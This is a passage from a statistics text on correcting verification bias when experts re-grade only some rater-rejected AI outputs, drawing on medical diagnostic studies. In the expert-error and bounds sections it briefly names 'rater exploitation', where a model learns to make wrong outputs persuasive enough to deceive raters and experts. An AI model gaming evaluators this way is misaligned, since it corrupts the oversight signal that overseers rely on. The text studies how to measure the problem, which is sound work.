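In the chest-pain study described earlier, the correction lowered the sensitivity of the heart ultrasound from 74.1% to 24.0%. Alonzo gives the counts behind these figures. Of the 80 patients with a positive test, doctors examined the arteries of 50 and found disease in 43. Of the 407 with a negative test, they examined 28 and found disease in 15. Applying these disease rates to everyone tested gives about 69 diseased patients among the positives and 218 among the negatives, so the corrected sensitivity is 69 out of 287, or 24%.

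So the corrected sensitivity of 24.0% is right only if more than half of the 407 patients with a negative test had diseased arteries, a rate estimated from the 28 who were examined. The confidence interval is about 16% to 32%, but it covers only sampling error. Doctors who order an invasive examination despite a negative test probably have some other reason to suspect disease, so the rate among the 379 unexamined patients may be lower. If only a tenth of them had diseased arteries, sensitivity would be about 57%. The corrected figure may therefore be too low, although the naive 74.1% was certainly wrong.

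A breast cancer study offers a rare chance to check the assumption against other evidence. In fine needle aspiration, a doctor draws cells from a lump and a specialist examines them under a microscope. El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret (2022), in *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, studied 1,820 breast tumours, of which 842 tested positive, 771 tested negative, and the rest had unclear or unusable results. The gold standard was histology, the examination of a tissue sample. Nearly all the positives had it, but only 139 of the 771 negatives did, and 24 of those 139 were malignant. The naive sensitivity was 97%, and the Begg–Greenes correction lowered it to 86%.

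The correction assigns cancer to 17% (24/139) of the 632 negatives without histology, or about 109 cancers. But doctors followed 472 of those tumours with breast imaging for 18 months and found one cancer, when a 17% rate would mean about 81. El Chamieh and colleagues put the sensitivity of imaging at around 85% elsewhere in their analysis, so doctors should have found nearly 70 of the 81. It seems more likely that women with negative needle tests had histology because something else about the lump looked wrong. In that case, the naive 97% may well be closer to the truth than the corrected 86%.

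Imputation, which in this study also used the patient's age, tumour size and a score for the breast images, gave 87%. These variables should have captured part of the reason for choosing histology, and they hardly changed the result. However, El Chamieh and colleagues had no access to the physical examination findings, which also influenced the choice.

Model outputs can reach experts in a similar way, for instance when a user appeals a rejection. Users presumably appeal most often when the output was good, so scaling up from the appeals to all rejections would make raters look far stricter than they are. It would also inflate the false-positive rate, because the correction would count too few wrong outputs among the rejections.

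### Weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimates

Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer by counting each re-graded output as one divided by its chance of being re-graded. An output with a one in five chance counts as five, representing itself and four similar outputs that nobody checked. In the running example, the 70 wrong rejections count as 350 and the 150 wrong approvals as 150, so the false-positive rate is again 30%. In the example with confidence, experts re-graded 40% of the unsure rejections and 10% of the confident ones, so the weights are 2.5 and 10. The 28 correct outputs among the unsure rejections count as 70, and the 3 among the confident ones count as 30.

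The method is most useful when the auditor deliberately varied the chance of a re-grade from one output to the next, for example by making it rise smoothly with the reward-model score. The outputs then have no natural groups to scale up, but each has a known weight. However, very small probabilities produce very large weights. A single wrong output that had a 1% chance of a re-grade counts as 100 outputs and can change the whole estimate. If the auditor did not set the probabilities, a model has to estimate them from the recorded features, and Alonzo reports that a badly specified model gives biased results.

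Multiple imputation predicts the missing grades. The analyst fits a model to the re-graded outputs that estimates the probability that an output is correct, based on the rater's verdict and other recorded features. For each output without a grade, the analyst then draws "correct" or "wrong" at random with that probability, and calculates both error rates from the completed table in the ordinary way. The analyst repeats this many times and averages the results. The variance of the final estimate combines the ordinary sampling variance within each completed table with the variance between tables, which reflects how uncertain the missing grades are.

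Imputation works well with many variables, including continuous ones such as length, and most statistical software can do it. But small numbers are still a problem. In the prostate study, Day and colleagues had only 16 confirmed cancers from which to build a prediction model. With ordinary logistic regression, they estimated the sensitivity of MRI at 82.2%. Adding a penalty that reduces small-sample bias raised the estimate to 87.5%, and the penalized model predicted no cancers among the men without a biopsy.

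Doubly robust estimators combine predictions with weights. To estimate how many rejected outputs are correct, the analyst adds up the predictions for all of them and then corrects the total by the errors that the experts exposed:

estimated correct = sum of all predictions + sum over re-graded outputs of (expert grade − prediction) / verification probability,

where the expert grade is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one.

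Suppose an AI grader judges 60 of the 450 rejections correct, when the true number is 100. In the random sample of 90, it would judge about 12 correct, and the experts find 20. Dividing the shortfall of 8 by the verification probability of 0.2 gives 40, and adding this to 60 gives 100. The estimate is right even though the AI grader was badly wrong, because the auditor knew the verification probabilities.

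If the predictions are right on average but the probabilities are wrong, the errors cancel out and the second sum stays near zero. The estimate is therefore sound in large samples if either the prediction model or the verification model is correct, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. Alonzo and Pepe, who developed versions for medical tests that give a score, recommended it over the alternatives. In an audit with known probabilities, the predictions can only affect precision, so an auditor can use a cheap AI grader without having to trust it. But if both models are wrong, the estimate can be biased. Like the other methods, this one also assumes that grades are missing at random.

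### The dispute over imputation

Harel and Zhou (2006), in *Multiple imputation for correcting verification bias*, argued that imputation was better than the older Begg–Greenes correction, which they said underestimated sensitivity and overestimated specificity relative to imputation, even when only the test result influenced verification. That would have been surprising, since both methods fill in the missing diagnoses from the same observed proportions.

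Their 2005 working paper of the same title shows how large the apparent difference was. One example is diaphanography, which tests for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Of 67 people with a positive result, 37 received the gold standard test, and 26 of those had cancer. Of 833 with a negative result, 51 received it, and 7 had cancer. The Begg–Greenes correction gave a sensitivity of 28.0%, while five forms of imputation gave between 70.6% and 71.8%. A hand calculation supports the Begg–Greenes figure. Applying the cancer rates among verified people to everyone in each group gives about 47 cancers among the positives and 114 among the negatives, and 47 out of 161 is 29%.

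De Groot, Janssen and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple imputation to correct for partial verification bias revisited*, repeated the comparison and found that the two methods give similar results. They traced the claimed difference to a computational error. Harel and Zhou acknowledged the error the same year in a published *Correction*, explaining that a typing mistake had made their program add up columns instead of rows, so they had reported the positive and negative predictive values as sensitivity and specificity. The positive predictive value here is 26/37, or 70.3%, which accounts for the figure near 71%. With the error fixed, the imputation methods gave sensitivities between 29.2% and 30.4%, and the Begg–Greenes correction gave 29.2%.

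The *Correction* mentions only the breast cancer data, but the working paper's liver scan example shows the same pattern. Imputation supposedly gave a sensitivity of about 87% and a specificity of about 67%, close to the two predictive values of 87.8% and 66.7%. Two specialists in diagnostic statistics had thus confused sensitivity and specificity with the predictive values, as auditors of model outputs do, and the results looked plausible enough to publish.

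The *Correction* appeared in print before the paper by de Groot and colleagues and did not cite it, although it was already online. The journal's editors published an apology to de Groot and colleagues and to readers.

Harel and Zhou maintained that their conclusions still held, because the error had not affected the simulations behind them. The working paper's simulations support a narrower claim. In studies of 50 to 200 patients with a true sensitivity of 90%, the Begg–Greenes estimates averaged between 90.2% and 90.6%, closer to the truth than any form of imputation. Imputation did better in a simulated screening study of 900 people, where only 3% had the disease and doctors verified 6% of the negatives. There the Begg–Greenes correction overstated sensitivity by 64% of its true value, and imputation by about 23%. On average, such a study would include only one verified patient whose disease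 the test had missed. When it includes none, the correction gives a sensitivity of 100%, whereas imputation uses a prior distribution that keeps its estimates away from such extremes.

They also reported that imputation gave more reliable confidence intervals. With 50 patients and a true sensitivity of 95%, the Begg–Greenes interval contained the true value in only 33% of simulations, against 93% for the best form of imputation. This advantage is probably real, and again comes from tables with an empty cell. Their claim that imputation gives narrower intervals for specificity is more doubtful. For 200 patients, they report a width of 0.32 for the Begg–Greenes interval and 0.157 for the best imputation method. But the standard formula gives a width of about 0.155 when applied to the expected counts for that simulation, so they may have made a second error.

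In a fuller comparison, *Correcting for partial verification bias* (2011), the same Dutch group took data on 1,292 patients from a study of deep vein thrombosis, deleted diagnoses according to various rules, and checked how well each method recovered the original accuracy. Both methods worked when the rule was known, but the group recommended imputation when it was complex or unknown. Imputation lets an auditor include many recorded variables without working out which ones affected selection for verification, but it cannot correct for a factor that nobody recorded.

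Arifin and Yusof's tutorial, first published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2022, shows how an analyst would apply these methods today and comes with an R package. They run several corrections on the same 2,688 heart patients, with and without the patient's age as an extra variable. For the Begg–Greenes correction, they obtain confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data (here 999 times) and recalculating the result each time. For imputation, they create 85 completed tables, following a rule of thumb that the number should match the percentage of cases with missing data.

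| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 97.5% | 14.4% |
| Begg–Greenes | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| Begg–Greenes with age | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Multiple imputation | 80.3% | 58.7% |
| Multiple imputation with age | 81.8% | 58.6% |

The four corrected sensitivities lie within four percentage points of each other. The sampling error is much larger. The interval for the plain Begg–Greenes sensitivity is wide, from 68% to 93%, because only five verified patients had the disease and a negative scan. The interval for specificity, which corresponds to the raters' false-positive rate, is narrower, from 55% to 62%.

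All four corrections assume that the grades are missing at random, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption holds. When Arifin and Yusof also fitted a model in which a patient's chance of verification could depend on the disease itself, estimated sensitivity fell to 71.2% and specificity rose to 64.4%.

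## Bounds and sensitivity analysis when re-graded outputs are not a random sample

Without assuming that grades are missing at random, an auditor cannot give a single figure for either error rate, but can still use the re-grades to rule out many values.

### Limits that need no assumptions

Suppose experts re-grade all 550 approvals and none of the 450 rejections. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls the medical version of this "extreme verification bias". An auditor can still put limits on both error rates. Let x be the number of wrong outputs among the rejections. It is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 450, and

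FPR = 150 / (150 + x)

FNR = (450 − x) / (850 − x).

If every rejected output is incorrect, the false-positive rate is 150/600, or 25%, and the false-negative rate is zero. If every rejected output is correct, the false-positive rate is 100% and the false-negative rate is 450/850, or 52.9%.

| Wrong outputs among the 450 rejections | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 25.0% | 0% |
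| 400 | 27.3% | 11.1% |
| 350 (the true number) | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 225 | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| 0 | 100% | 52.9% |

The false-positive and false-negative rates rise together. Each rejected output that turns out to be correct adds a false negative and reduces the total number of wrong outputs, so the 150 wrong approvals become a larger share of that total. The possible pairs of rates therefore lie on a single curve, and an auditor who learned one rate would know the other. For example, a false-positive rate of 30% can occur only with a false-negative rate of 20%.

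Whatever the rejected outputs contain, these raters approved at least 25% of the wrong outputs, which is the lower limit on the false-positive rate. The upper limit of 100% rules nothing out, but the weak assumption that raters do no worse than chance lowers it to 55%. Under that assumption, rejected outputs are wrong at least as often as approved ones, so at least 27.3% of them are wrong, and the false-negative rate is at most 45%. Outside knowledge about the model narrows the limits further. If earlier work on the same tasks suggests that between 450 and 550 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the false-positive rate lies between 27.3% and 33.3%, and the false-negative rate between 11.1% and 27.3%.

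Re-grading some rejections without knowing how they were chosen can leave wide bounds on the error rates. If 90 rejections are re-graded and 70 are wrong and 20 correct, the other 360 could be any mix of wrong and correct outputs. The false-positive rate could then be anywhere from 25.9% to 68.2%, and the false-negative rate from 4.8% to 48.7%. Even after 225 rejections have been re-graded, with the same proportions wrong and correct, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 27.3% to 46.2%.

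### The region of possible pairs

Kosinski and Barnhart (2003), in *A global sensitivity analysis of performance of a medical diagnostic test*, worked out the general form, in which some positive cases may lack the gold standard too. Let w and c be the numbers of outputs that experts graded wrong and correct, with subscript 1 for approvals and 0 for rejections as before. Let U1 and U0 be the numbers left ungraded, of which y and x are wrong. Then

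FPR = (w1 + y) / (w1 + y + w0 + x)

FNR = (c0 + U0 − x) / (c0 + U0 − x + c1 + U1 − y).

Calculating both rates for every possible y and x gives all the pairs consistent with the data. Kosinski and Barnhart call this set the "test ignorance region" and plot it in terms of sensitivity and specificity. With ungraded cases in both groups, the curve widens into a band. They call their method global because it covers every possibility, whereas the usual sensitivity analysis fits one model of how cases were selected and varies its settings a little.

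The chest-pain study shows why the two rates should be considered together. Given Alonzo's counts, the sensitivity of the heart ultrasound could be anywhere from 10% to 83% and its specificity anywhere from 26% to 98%. The naive values of 74.1% and 65.0% each fall inside those ranges, but they cannot both be correct. A sensitivity of 74.1% is possible only if at most ten of the 379 unexamined patients with a negative test had diseased arteries, and in that case the specificity would be at least 91%.

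Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, recommend using the region as a check. If the naive pair falls outside it, the diagnoses cannot be missing purely by chance. The check is of little use to an auditor who has re-graded every approval, because the naive pair then falls outside the region whenever even one rejection is ungraded. The Begg–Greenes estimate always falls inside the region, because the correction fills in the missing grades with possible numbers, so falling inside is not evidence that the estimate is right.

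These limits also leave out sampling error, which is reasonable if the auditor cares only about these 1,000 outputs. To draw conclusions about the raters' work in general, the auditor has to widen the limits at both ends.

### Rejections re-graded for a reason

When an expert re-grades a rejected output, it is often because a user appealed, two raters disagreed, or the expert glanced at the output and suspected the verdict was wrong. If the reason is related to whether the output is correct, even after accounting for everything the auditor recorded, statisticians say the grades are "missing not at random" or that the missingness is "non-ignorable".

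In 1993 Zhou extended the Begg–Greenes correction to such cases. As Alonzo explains, the extension uses one ratio for each test result: the chance that a diseased patient gets the gold standard, divided by the chance that a healthy patient with the same result does. For rejected outputs it is easier to turn the ratio over and write

k = P(re-graded | wrong and rejected) / P(re-graded | correct and rejected).

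If k is 1, selection does not depend on correctness. Suppose k is 2, perhaps because the developers collect striking failures, and experts re-grade all the approvals and 90 rejections. Those 90 include 22.5% of the 350 rejected outputs that are wrong and 11.25% of the 100 that are correct, or about 79 wrong and 11 correct. A random sample would have contained 70 and 20 on average. The Begg–Greenes correction multiplies the counts by five, which gives estimates of 394 wrong and 56 correct. The estimated false-positive rate is then 150/544, or 27.6%, compared with a true rate of 30%, and the estimated false-negative rate is 56/456, or 12.3%, compared with a true rate of 20%.

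An auditor who knew k could correct the bias. Selection doubled the odds that a re-graded output the rater had rejected was wrong, from 3.5 to 7. Halving the observed odds gives 350 wrong outputs among the 450 rejections, which yields the correct value for both error rates.

In practice nobody knows k. Arifin and Yusof say that analysts therefore enter a range of possible ratios and report the lowest and highest results. For an auditor who found 79 wrong and 11 correct, the results are:

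| Assumed k | Wrong outputs among the 450 rejections | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 420 | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| 1 (Begg–Greenes) | 394 | 27.6% | 12.3% |
| 2 (the true value) | 350 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 315 | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 286 | 34.4% | 29.0% |

The data limit k to between about 0.18 and 33. At 33, experts have already seen every wrong rejection, and at 0.18 they have seen every correct rejection. Varying k over this whole range reproduces the assumption-free limits, so choosing a narrower range means assuming that the true rates lie in only part of the region those limits allow. A claim about rater exploitation is fairly safe here because the false-positive rate stays between 26% and 35% throughout the table, whereas the false-negative rate varies fourfold.

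If experts also select some of the approvals, that group needs its own ratio. Alonzo writes that Zhou's estimates reduce to those of Begg and Greenes when the two ratios are equal, but according to the verbal definition, both ratios must equal 1. If wrong outputs were twice as likely to be re-graded in both verdict groups, the Begg–Greenes correction would give 37.4% and 15.2%.

Appeals bias the estimates in the opposite direction. If a rejected output that is correct is five times as likely to reach an expert as one that is wrong, 90 re-grades contain about 53 correct outputs and 37 wrong ones. The corrected rates are then 44.7% and 39.8%.

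### What records can and cannot repair

Suppose users appealed 50 of the 450 rejections, and 40 of those outputs were correct. Of the 400 rejected outputs that nobody appealed, 60 were also correct. Experts re-grade all 50 appealed outputs and a random 40 of the rest, and find 40 + 6 = 46 correct outputs. Scaling up from all 90 together gives a false-positive rate of 40.5% and a false-negative rate of 36.5%. If someone recorded which outputs users had appealed, the auditor can scale up the two groups separately, as with the raters' confidence, and recover the true rates of 30% and 20%.

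Without those 40 other re-grades, we could learn little about the false-positive rate from the experts' review of appeals. The 400 remaining rejections could all be correct or all be wrong, so the rate could be anywhere from 26.8% to 93.8%.

A recorded variable can correct the estimate only if experts have graded some outputs at each of its values and if it accounts, alone or with other records, for the link between selection for expert grading and correctness. Disagreement between two raters could qualify if both graded every output. A reward-model score could also qualify if outputs above a threshold go to experts, provided that experts also grade some below it.

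Selection is harder to deal with when an expert skims the rejections and picks those that look right, because the choice depends on each output's content and is already partly a grade. If the expert noted a degree of suspicion for all 450 rejections, the auditor could treat it like any other variable. A list of the outputs the expert picked is not enough, since nobody knows how the others looked. If the developer deleted the rejected outputs, no record about them can replace the missing grades, and the auditor has to rely on bounds or on a model's assumptions.

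Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest comparing the recorded characteristics of cases with and without the gold standard. A difference suggests possible bias, but similar groups may still differ in some unrecorded characteristic. They also expect that imputation will probably reduce bias even when some of the variables that influenced selection are unavailable. This is plausible in general, but the breast tumours that El Chamieh and colleagues studied look like an exception, because the naive sensitivity may well have been closer to the truth than the corrected one.

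Some methods try to estimate how outputs were selected for re-grading. A second method by Kosinski and Barnhart, described by Arifin and Yusof, fits three logistic regressions. For model outputs, these would predict whether an output is correct, whether the rater approves it given its correctness, and whether an expert re-grades it given both. The computer assigns each ungraded output a provisional probability of being correct, fits the regressions, updates the probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stabilize. One Bayesian version puts a prior distribution on Zhou's ratios, and another puts priors on the regression coefficients.

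Alonzo says an analyst can use such a model to test whether grades are missing at random, by checking whether correctness helps to predict verification. De Groot and colleagues say the data at hand cannot test this assumption. Both claims are defensible, because the test relies on the assumed form of the regressions as well as on the data. The running example with no extra variables has seven unknowns: the share of correct outputs, the raters' two error rates and four verification probabilities. The audit supplies only five independent numbers. Adding task type or length supplies more, but these allow the analyst to test the assumption only if the analyst also assumes, for instance, that task type does not change how the other factors influence selection. If that is false, the test can strongly support the wrong conclusion.

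### When the experts are wrong too

The analysis so far assumes that the expert's grades are correct. Suppose instead that experts misjudge 10% of outputs in each direction, regardless of the rater's decision. Among the approvals, they mark 135 of the 150 wrong outputs and 40 of the 400 correct ones as wrong, a total of 175. Among the rejections, they mark 315 of the 350 wrong outputs and 10 of the 100 correct ones as wrong, a total of 325. The false-positive rate becomes 175/500, or 35%, and the false-negative rate 125/500, or 25%. Re-grading a random sample of rejections would give the same rates on average, because random sampling corrects for selection but not for expert error.

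Raters look worse because an expert's mistake makes a correct verdict look like an error. *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias* (Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2010) describes this as the typical result in medicine. It depends on experts and raters making unrelated mistakes. If the same outputs deceive both, the bias reverses and raters look better than they are. If experts still misjudge 50 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones, but only ones that the raters also misjudged, the false-positive rate appears to be 20% and the false-negative rate 10%. This case is more worrying for rater exploitation, because the errors that a model has learned to make most convincing are also the most likely to deceive an expert.

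Expert error also makes the apparent false-positive rate depend on the model's quality. The better model from the opening example has 800 correct outputs, and the same raters have a true false-positive rate of 30%. Experts who err at random 10% of the time would mark 118 approved outputs and 142 rejected outputs as wrong, which gives an apparent rate of 45.4%. A developer would see the apparent rate rise from 35% to 45.4% because the model had improved.

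An auditor who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them. When experts err 10% of the time in each direction, the share of outputs they mark as wrong in any group equals 0.1 + 0.8 × the share that is actually wrong. They marked 31.8% of approvals as wrong, so the true share is (0.318 − 0.1)/0.8, or 27.3%. The same calculation changes the share for rejections from 72.2% to 77.8%, and the Begg–Greenes formula then gives 30% and 20%. An auditor who wrongly assumed that the experts erred 5% of the time would get 32.8% and 22.8%.

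The audit data alone are not enough to estimate how often experts err. Lu and colleagues count five unknowns in a two-stage study: how common the condition is, and the sensitivity and specificity of both the test and the reference. The useful data consist of only three numbers, the share of positive tests and the share of positive references within each test group, so at least two of the unknowns need substantial outside information. Their Bayesian model usually takes this information from prior distributions for the accuracy of the reference. It estimates all the parameters together, allowing for selection by test result and by one recorded characteristic.

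Lu and colleagues use the example of a dementia screening test given to 2,212 people over 65, in which older people and those with a positive screen were more likely to get a full clinical diagnosis. A review that compared clinical diagnoses with examinations of the brain after death had found sensitivities from 39% to 98% and specificities from 33% to 100%, although an earlier analysis of the screening test had treated the diagnosis as perfect. Because these ranges are so wide, the choice of prior has a large influence on the result, and Lu and colleagues advise checking several. They can also allow the test and the diagnosis to make the same mistakes, but this adds two more unknowns without adding any data.

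Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, get the missing information from the data by applying both tests to people from two populations with different rates of disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations and the tests' mistakes are independent, there are six unknowns and six numbers to estimate them from. An auditor might try this with an easy set of tasks and a hard one, but raters probably make more mistakes on hard tasks, and persuasive errors violate the independence assumption.

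Latent class analysis can use more tests in place of more populations. It treats the truth as unobserved and infers it from how several fallible tests agree. Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases*, applied it to a tuberculosis survey of 9,869 people in South Africa. Only people with a symptom or an abnormal chest X-ray were eligible for sputum tests, which miss some cases, and 4,942 of the 6,369 eligible people had the tests. The estimated prevalence was 0.9% when the model assumed that sputum results were missing at random and 0.7% when it did not, with heavily overlapping intervals. In simulations where the truth was known, both versions of the model reduced verification bias and reference standard bias, while an analysis of only the tested people remained biased.

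Counting every untested person as healthy also worked in those simulations, as long as fewer than 3% of people had the disease. Keter and colleagues had set the prevalence at only 0.1% among people with no symptoms and a normal X-ray, so the assumption was nearly true by design. The equivalent in an audit is to count every ungraded rejection as wrong. In the running example, where 22% of rejections are correct, that would give 25% and 0%.

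### A weaker grade for the rejections

A developer who saves expert time by having an automatic grader check the rejected outputs replaces partial verification bias with differential verification bias, described earlier. Most statistical work concerns partial verification. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, found 51 methods for studies in which some patients do not receive the gold standard test, and 48 of them are for studies that leave those patients unverified.

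The direction of the new bias depends on the automatic grader's mistakes. Suppose experts grade the approved outputs perfectly, and the automatic grader misjudges 20% of the wrong rejected outputs and 20% of the correct ones. It marks 300 as wrong and 150 as correct, so the false-positive rate appears to be 33.3% and the false-negative rate 27.3%, both too high. If the grader instead has the same biases as the raters, and marks all the wrong rejected outputs and 60 of the 100 correct ones as wrong, the rates appear to be 26.8% and 9.1%, both too low.

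*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* states that using a better reference standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. This matches the case of the prejudiced grader, and would fit a medical follow-up that misses disease in patients who tested negative. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says that the direction of the bias can vary, which is the safer general statement.

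Adding less accurate grades can bias a sound audit. When experts grade a random 90 rejections, the Begg–Greenes correction gives 30% and 20% on average. If the developer also sends the other 360 to the automatic grader that errs 20% of the time and pools all the grades, the rates become 32.6% and 25.9%. Naaktgeboren and colleagues warn that a less accurate second reference may increase the bias for this reason.

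One remedy is to model both references explicitly. *Adjusting for differential-verification bias in diagnostic-accuracy studies* (2011) treats them as two measures of a condition that nobody observes directly, and estimates the test's accuracy against each reference and in relation to that condition. In the elbow injury study discussed earlier, which the paper uses as its example, de Groot and colleagues report that 181 patients had an X-ray despite a negative elbow test, contrary to the protocol, and that these deviations made it possible to estimate the test's accuracy against X-ray alone. A developer can deliberately create similar evidence by having experts re-grade some of the rejected outputs that the automatic grader has already graded.

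Sometimes the references measure different things. De Groot and colleagues compare two ways of confirming appendicitis: examining the removed appendix under a microscope, which can reveal a few inflamed cells, and waiting to see whether the patient recovers without surgery. Many patients with slight inflammation would count as ill by the first standard and healthy by the second. The same problem arises with code if experts review the approved programs for quality while an automatic test suite checks the rejected ones, because a program can pass every test and still be unfit to use. The auditor can then report the share of approved programs that are wrong by the experts' standard and the share of rejected programs that are wrong by the tests' standard, but combining them into one false-positive rate would mix two definitions of "wrong".

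## Sampling rejected outputs at random

An auditor can make the missing-at-random assumption true by using a random number generator to select which rejections experts re-grade. Wrong and correct rejections are then equally likely to be re-graded, so the selection ratio k is 1 by design and the auditor doesn't have to guess it.

Medical researchers can seldom check a random sample of patients who test negative when the gold standard is invasive, but reading more health records harms no patient. In Tang and colleagues' method for algorithms that search these records, clinicians read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags and of a simple random sample of the rest. For model outputs, experts would re-grade all 550 approvals and, say, a random 90 of the 450 rejections.

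### The estimates and their margin of error

The sampling fraction f is the share of rejections that experts re-grade, here 20%. Tang and colleagues use inverse-probability weights, so each re-graded rejection counts as 1/f outputs, or five. Statisticians call the resulting totals Horvitz–Thompson estimates. In the notation of the earlier sections, with w for wrong outputs, c for correct ones, and subscript 1 for approvals and 0 for rejections,

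FPR = w1 / (w1 + w0/f)

FNR = (c0/f) / (c1 + c0/f).

If experts find 70 wrong and 20 correct outputs among the 90 rejections, the estimates are 30% and 20%, the same as with the Begg–Greenes correction. But because these 90 were drawn at random, they differ from the other 360 only by chance, and the auditor can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

Let R be the number of rejections, m0 the number that experts re-graded, and r the wrong share among those. The standard error of the estimated number of wrong rejections is

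SE(total) = R × √[(1 − f) × r × (1 − r) / (m0 − 1)],

which is 17.7 outputs in the example. The number of correct rejections has the same standard error, because the two numbers always add up to 450. The factor 1 − f is the finite-population correction. It makes the error smaller as experts re-grade more of the rejections, and zero once they have re-graded them all.

Experts have seen every approval, so Tang and colleagues treat those counts as fixed. All the uncertainty then comes from the rejections, and it affects the two rates as follows:

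SE(FPR) = w1 × SE(total) / (estimated number of wrong outputs)²

SE(FNR) = c1 × SE(total) / (estimated number of correct outputs)².

The standard errors (SE) are 1.1 percentage points for the false-positive rate and 2.8 for the false-negative rate. To calculate 95% confidence intervals, Tang and colleagues convert each rate p to log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have a standard error of SE/[p(1 − p)]. They add and subtract 1.96 of these standard errors and convert back, which keeps the limits between 0% and 100%. The intervals are 28.0% to 32.1% for the false-positive rate and 15.0% to 26.1% for the false-negative rate.

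The formula from Arifin and Yusof's tutorial gave a standard error of 2.3 points for the same false-positive rate, twice as large. The smaller error describes how far the estimate may be from the rate among these 1,000 outputs. The larger one also accounts for sampling variation, since another 1,000 outputs from the same model would have brought a different number of approvals and a different number of mistakes among them. An auditor needs the larger error to describe the raters' habits in general or to compare one model with another.

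### Tests against known answers

Tang and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 3,000 patients in 162 scenarios, which differed in how common the disease was (5%, 10% or 20%), how accurate the algorithm was, how many unflagged charts clinicians read (150, 275 or 400), and other factors. For each scenario they generated 2,000 groups, hid the outcomes of the unread charts, and compared the estimates with the truth. Weighting the sampled charts removed almost all of the bias in the naive estimates described earlier. The average error in specificity was close to zero, and sensitivity was about half a percentage point too high. Averaged over the scenarios, the 95% intervals contained the true value 94.1% to 96.1% of the time, depending on the measure.

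The remaining error in sensitivity arises because sensitivity is a ratio. The estimated number of missed cases is right on average, but dividing by a total that includes it produces a small bias, which can become serious when experts see only a tiny fraction of a large group. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) studies searches through large document collections, such as those lawyers make before a trial. Sensitivity is called recall there, and it is the share of relevant documents that a search finds. In one of the paper's examples, a search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among 100,000 others. If reviewers read 100 documents from each group, the estimated recall averages 31%, although the true value is 25%. In the running example, where experts re-grade a fifth of the rejections, the bias in either rate is at most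 about a tenth of a percentage point.

Tang and colleagues also tested slightly biased sampling. Among patients with similar predicted risk, the odds that a clinician read a patient's chart in the second round of sampling were 1.2 times as high for those with the disease as for those without it. Sensitivity estimates became too low, and their intervals missed the true value more often. An auditor who replaces a few randomly chosen rejected outputs with more interesting ones could cause the same kind of error.

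A test on real patients used data from 3,336 people treated for breast cancer at Duke University Health System. An algorithm used the diagnoses, procedures and treatments in their records to identify whose cancer had returned. Clinicians had read every chart, so the researchers knew the correct answers and could simulate reading only some of the charts. They repeated this simulation 500 times.

| Recurrence within | Patients | Unflagged charts sampled | True sensitivity | Average estimate | Typical error (root mean square) |
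|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2,503 | 125 | 63.0% | 65.5% | 13.6 points |
| 4 years | 2,051 | 150 | 64.7% | 65.7% | 11.1 points |
| 5 years | 1,649 | 175 | 67.9% | 69.4% | 8.0 points |

The estimates are close to the true values on average, but a single audit could be far off. At three years the algorithm had missed 40 recurrences among 2,367 unflagged patients, so a sample of 125 would contain about two of them, and roughly one sample in nine would contain none. Specificity was much easier to estimate, with typical errors below 0.1 percentage points, because nearly all unflagged patients were healthy. The intervals for sensitivity contained the true value at least 97% of the time. At four years, the intervals for specificity and overall accuracy contained the true value only about 90% and 88% of the time, so good average coverage in the simulations does not guarantee good coverage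 in every data set.

Model outputs should usually be easier in this respect. When 22% of rejections are correct, a sample of 90 contains about 20 correct ones.

### Choosing the number of rejections

The standard error formula also works in advance, if the auditor has a rough idea of what the sample will contain. Tang and colleagues take theirs from the algorithm's own predicted probabilities. They calculate the expected interval for several sample sizes and choose the smallest that is narrow enough for the rates they care about. An auditor could use a small random pilot, or an AI grader's predictions, in the same way. If 22% of the rejections are expected to be correct, the running example gives:

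| Rejections re-graded | Expected 95% interval, false-positive rate | Expected 95% interval, false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25.9% to 34.4% | 10.9% to 33.8% |
| 45 | 27.0% to 33.2% | 12.9% to 29.6% |
| 90 | 28.0% to 32.1% | 15.0% to 26.1% |
| 150 | 28.6% to 31.5% | 16.4% to 24.2% |
| 225 | 29.0% to 31.0% | 17.4% to 22.9% |

An auditor would need to re-grade a little over 100 rejections to estimate the false-negative rate to within five percentage points. Twenty-five are enough for the false-positive rate. Re-grading them adds little work to an audit that already re-grades 550 approvals, and without them the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

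These figures depend on the guess. If half of the rejections are correct, 90 re-grades would give a standard error of 2.3 points for the false-positive rate, about twice the planned value. To protect against a bad guess, the auditor can draw 30 rejections at random as a pilot, use them to plan, and then draw the rest at random from those that remain. The two draws together are still a simple random sample, provided that the auditor fixes the final number after the pilot and does not stop early because the results look good.

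The total number of re-grades is a poor guide to precision. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people and estimated the area under the curve, a measure of a test's accuracy across all thresholds. When doctors verified 60% of people against the gold standard but almost nobody with a low test result, they usually found no missed cases in the lowest fifth of test results, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. When doctors verified only 10% of people but spread them more evenly across the test results, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

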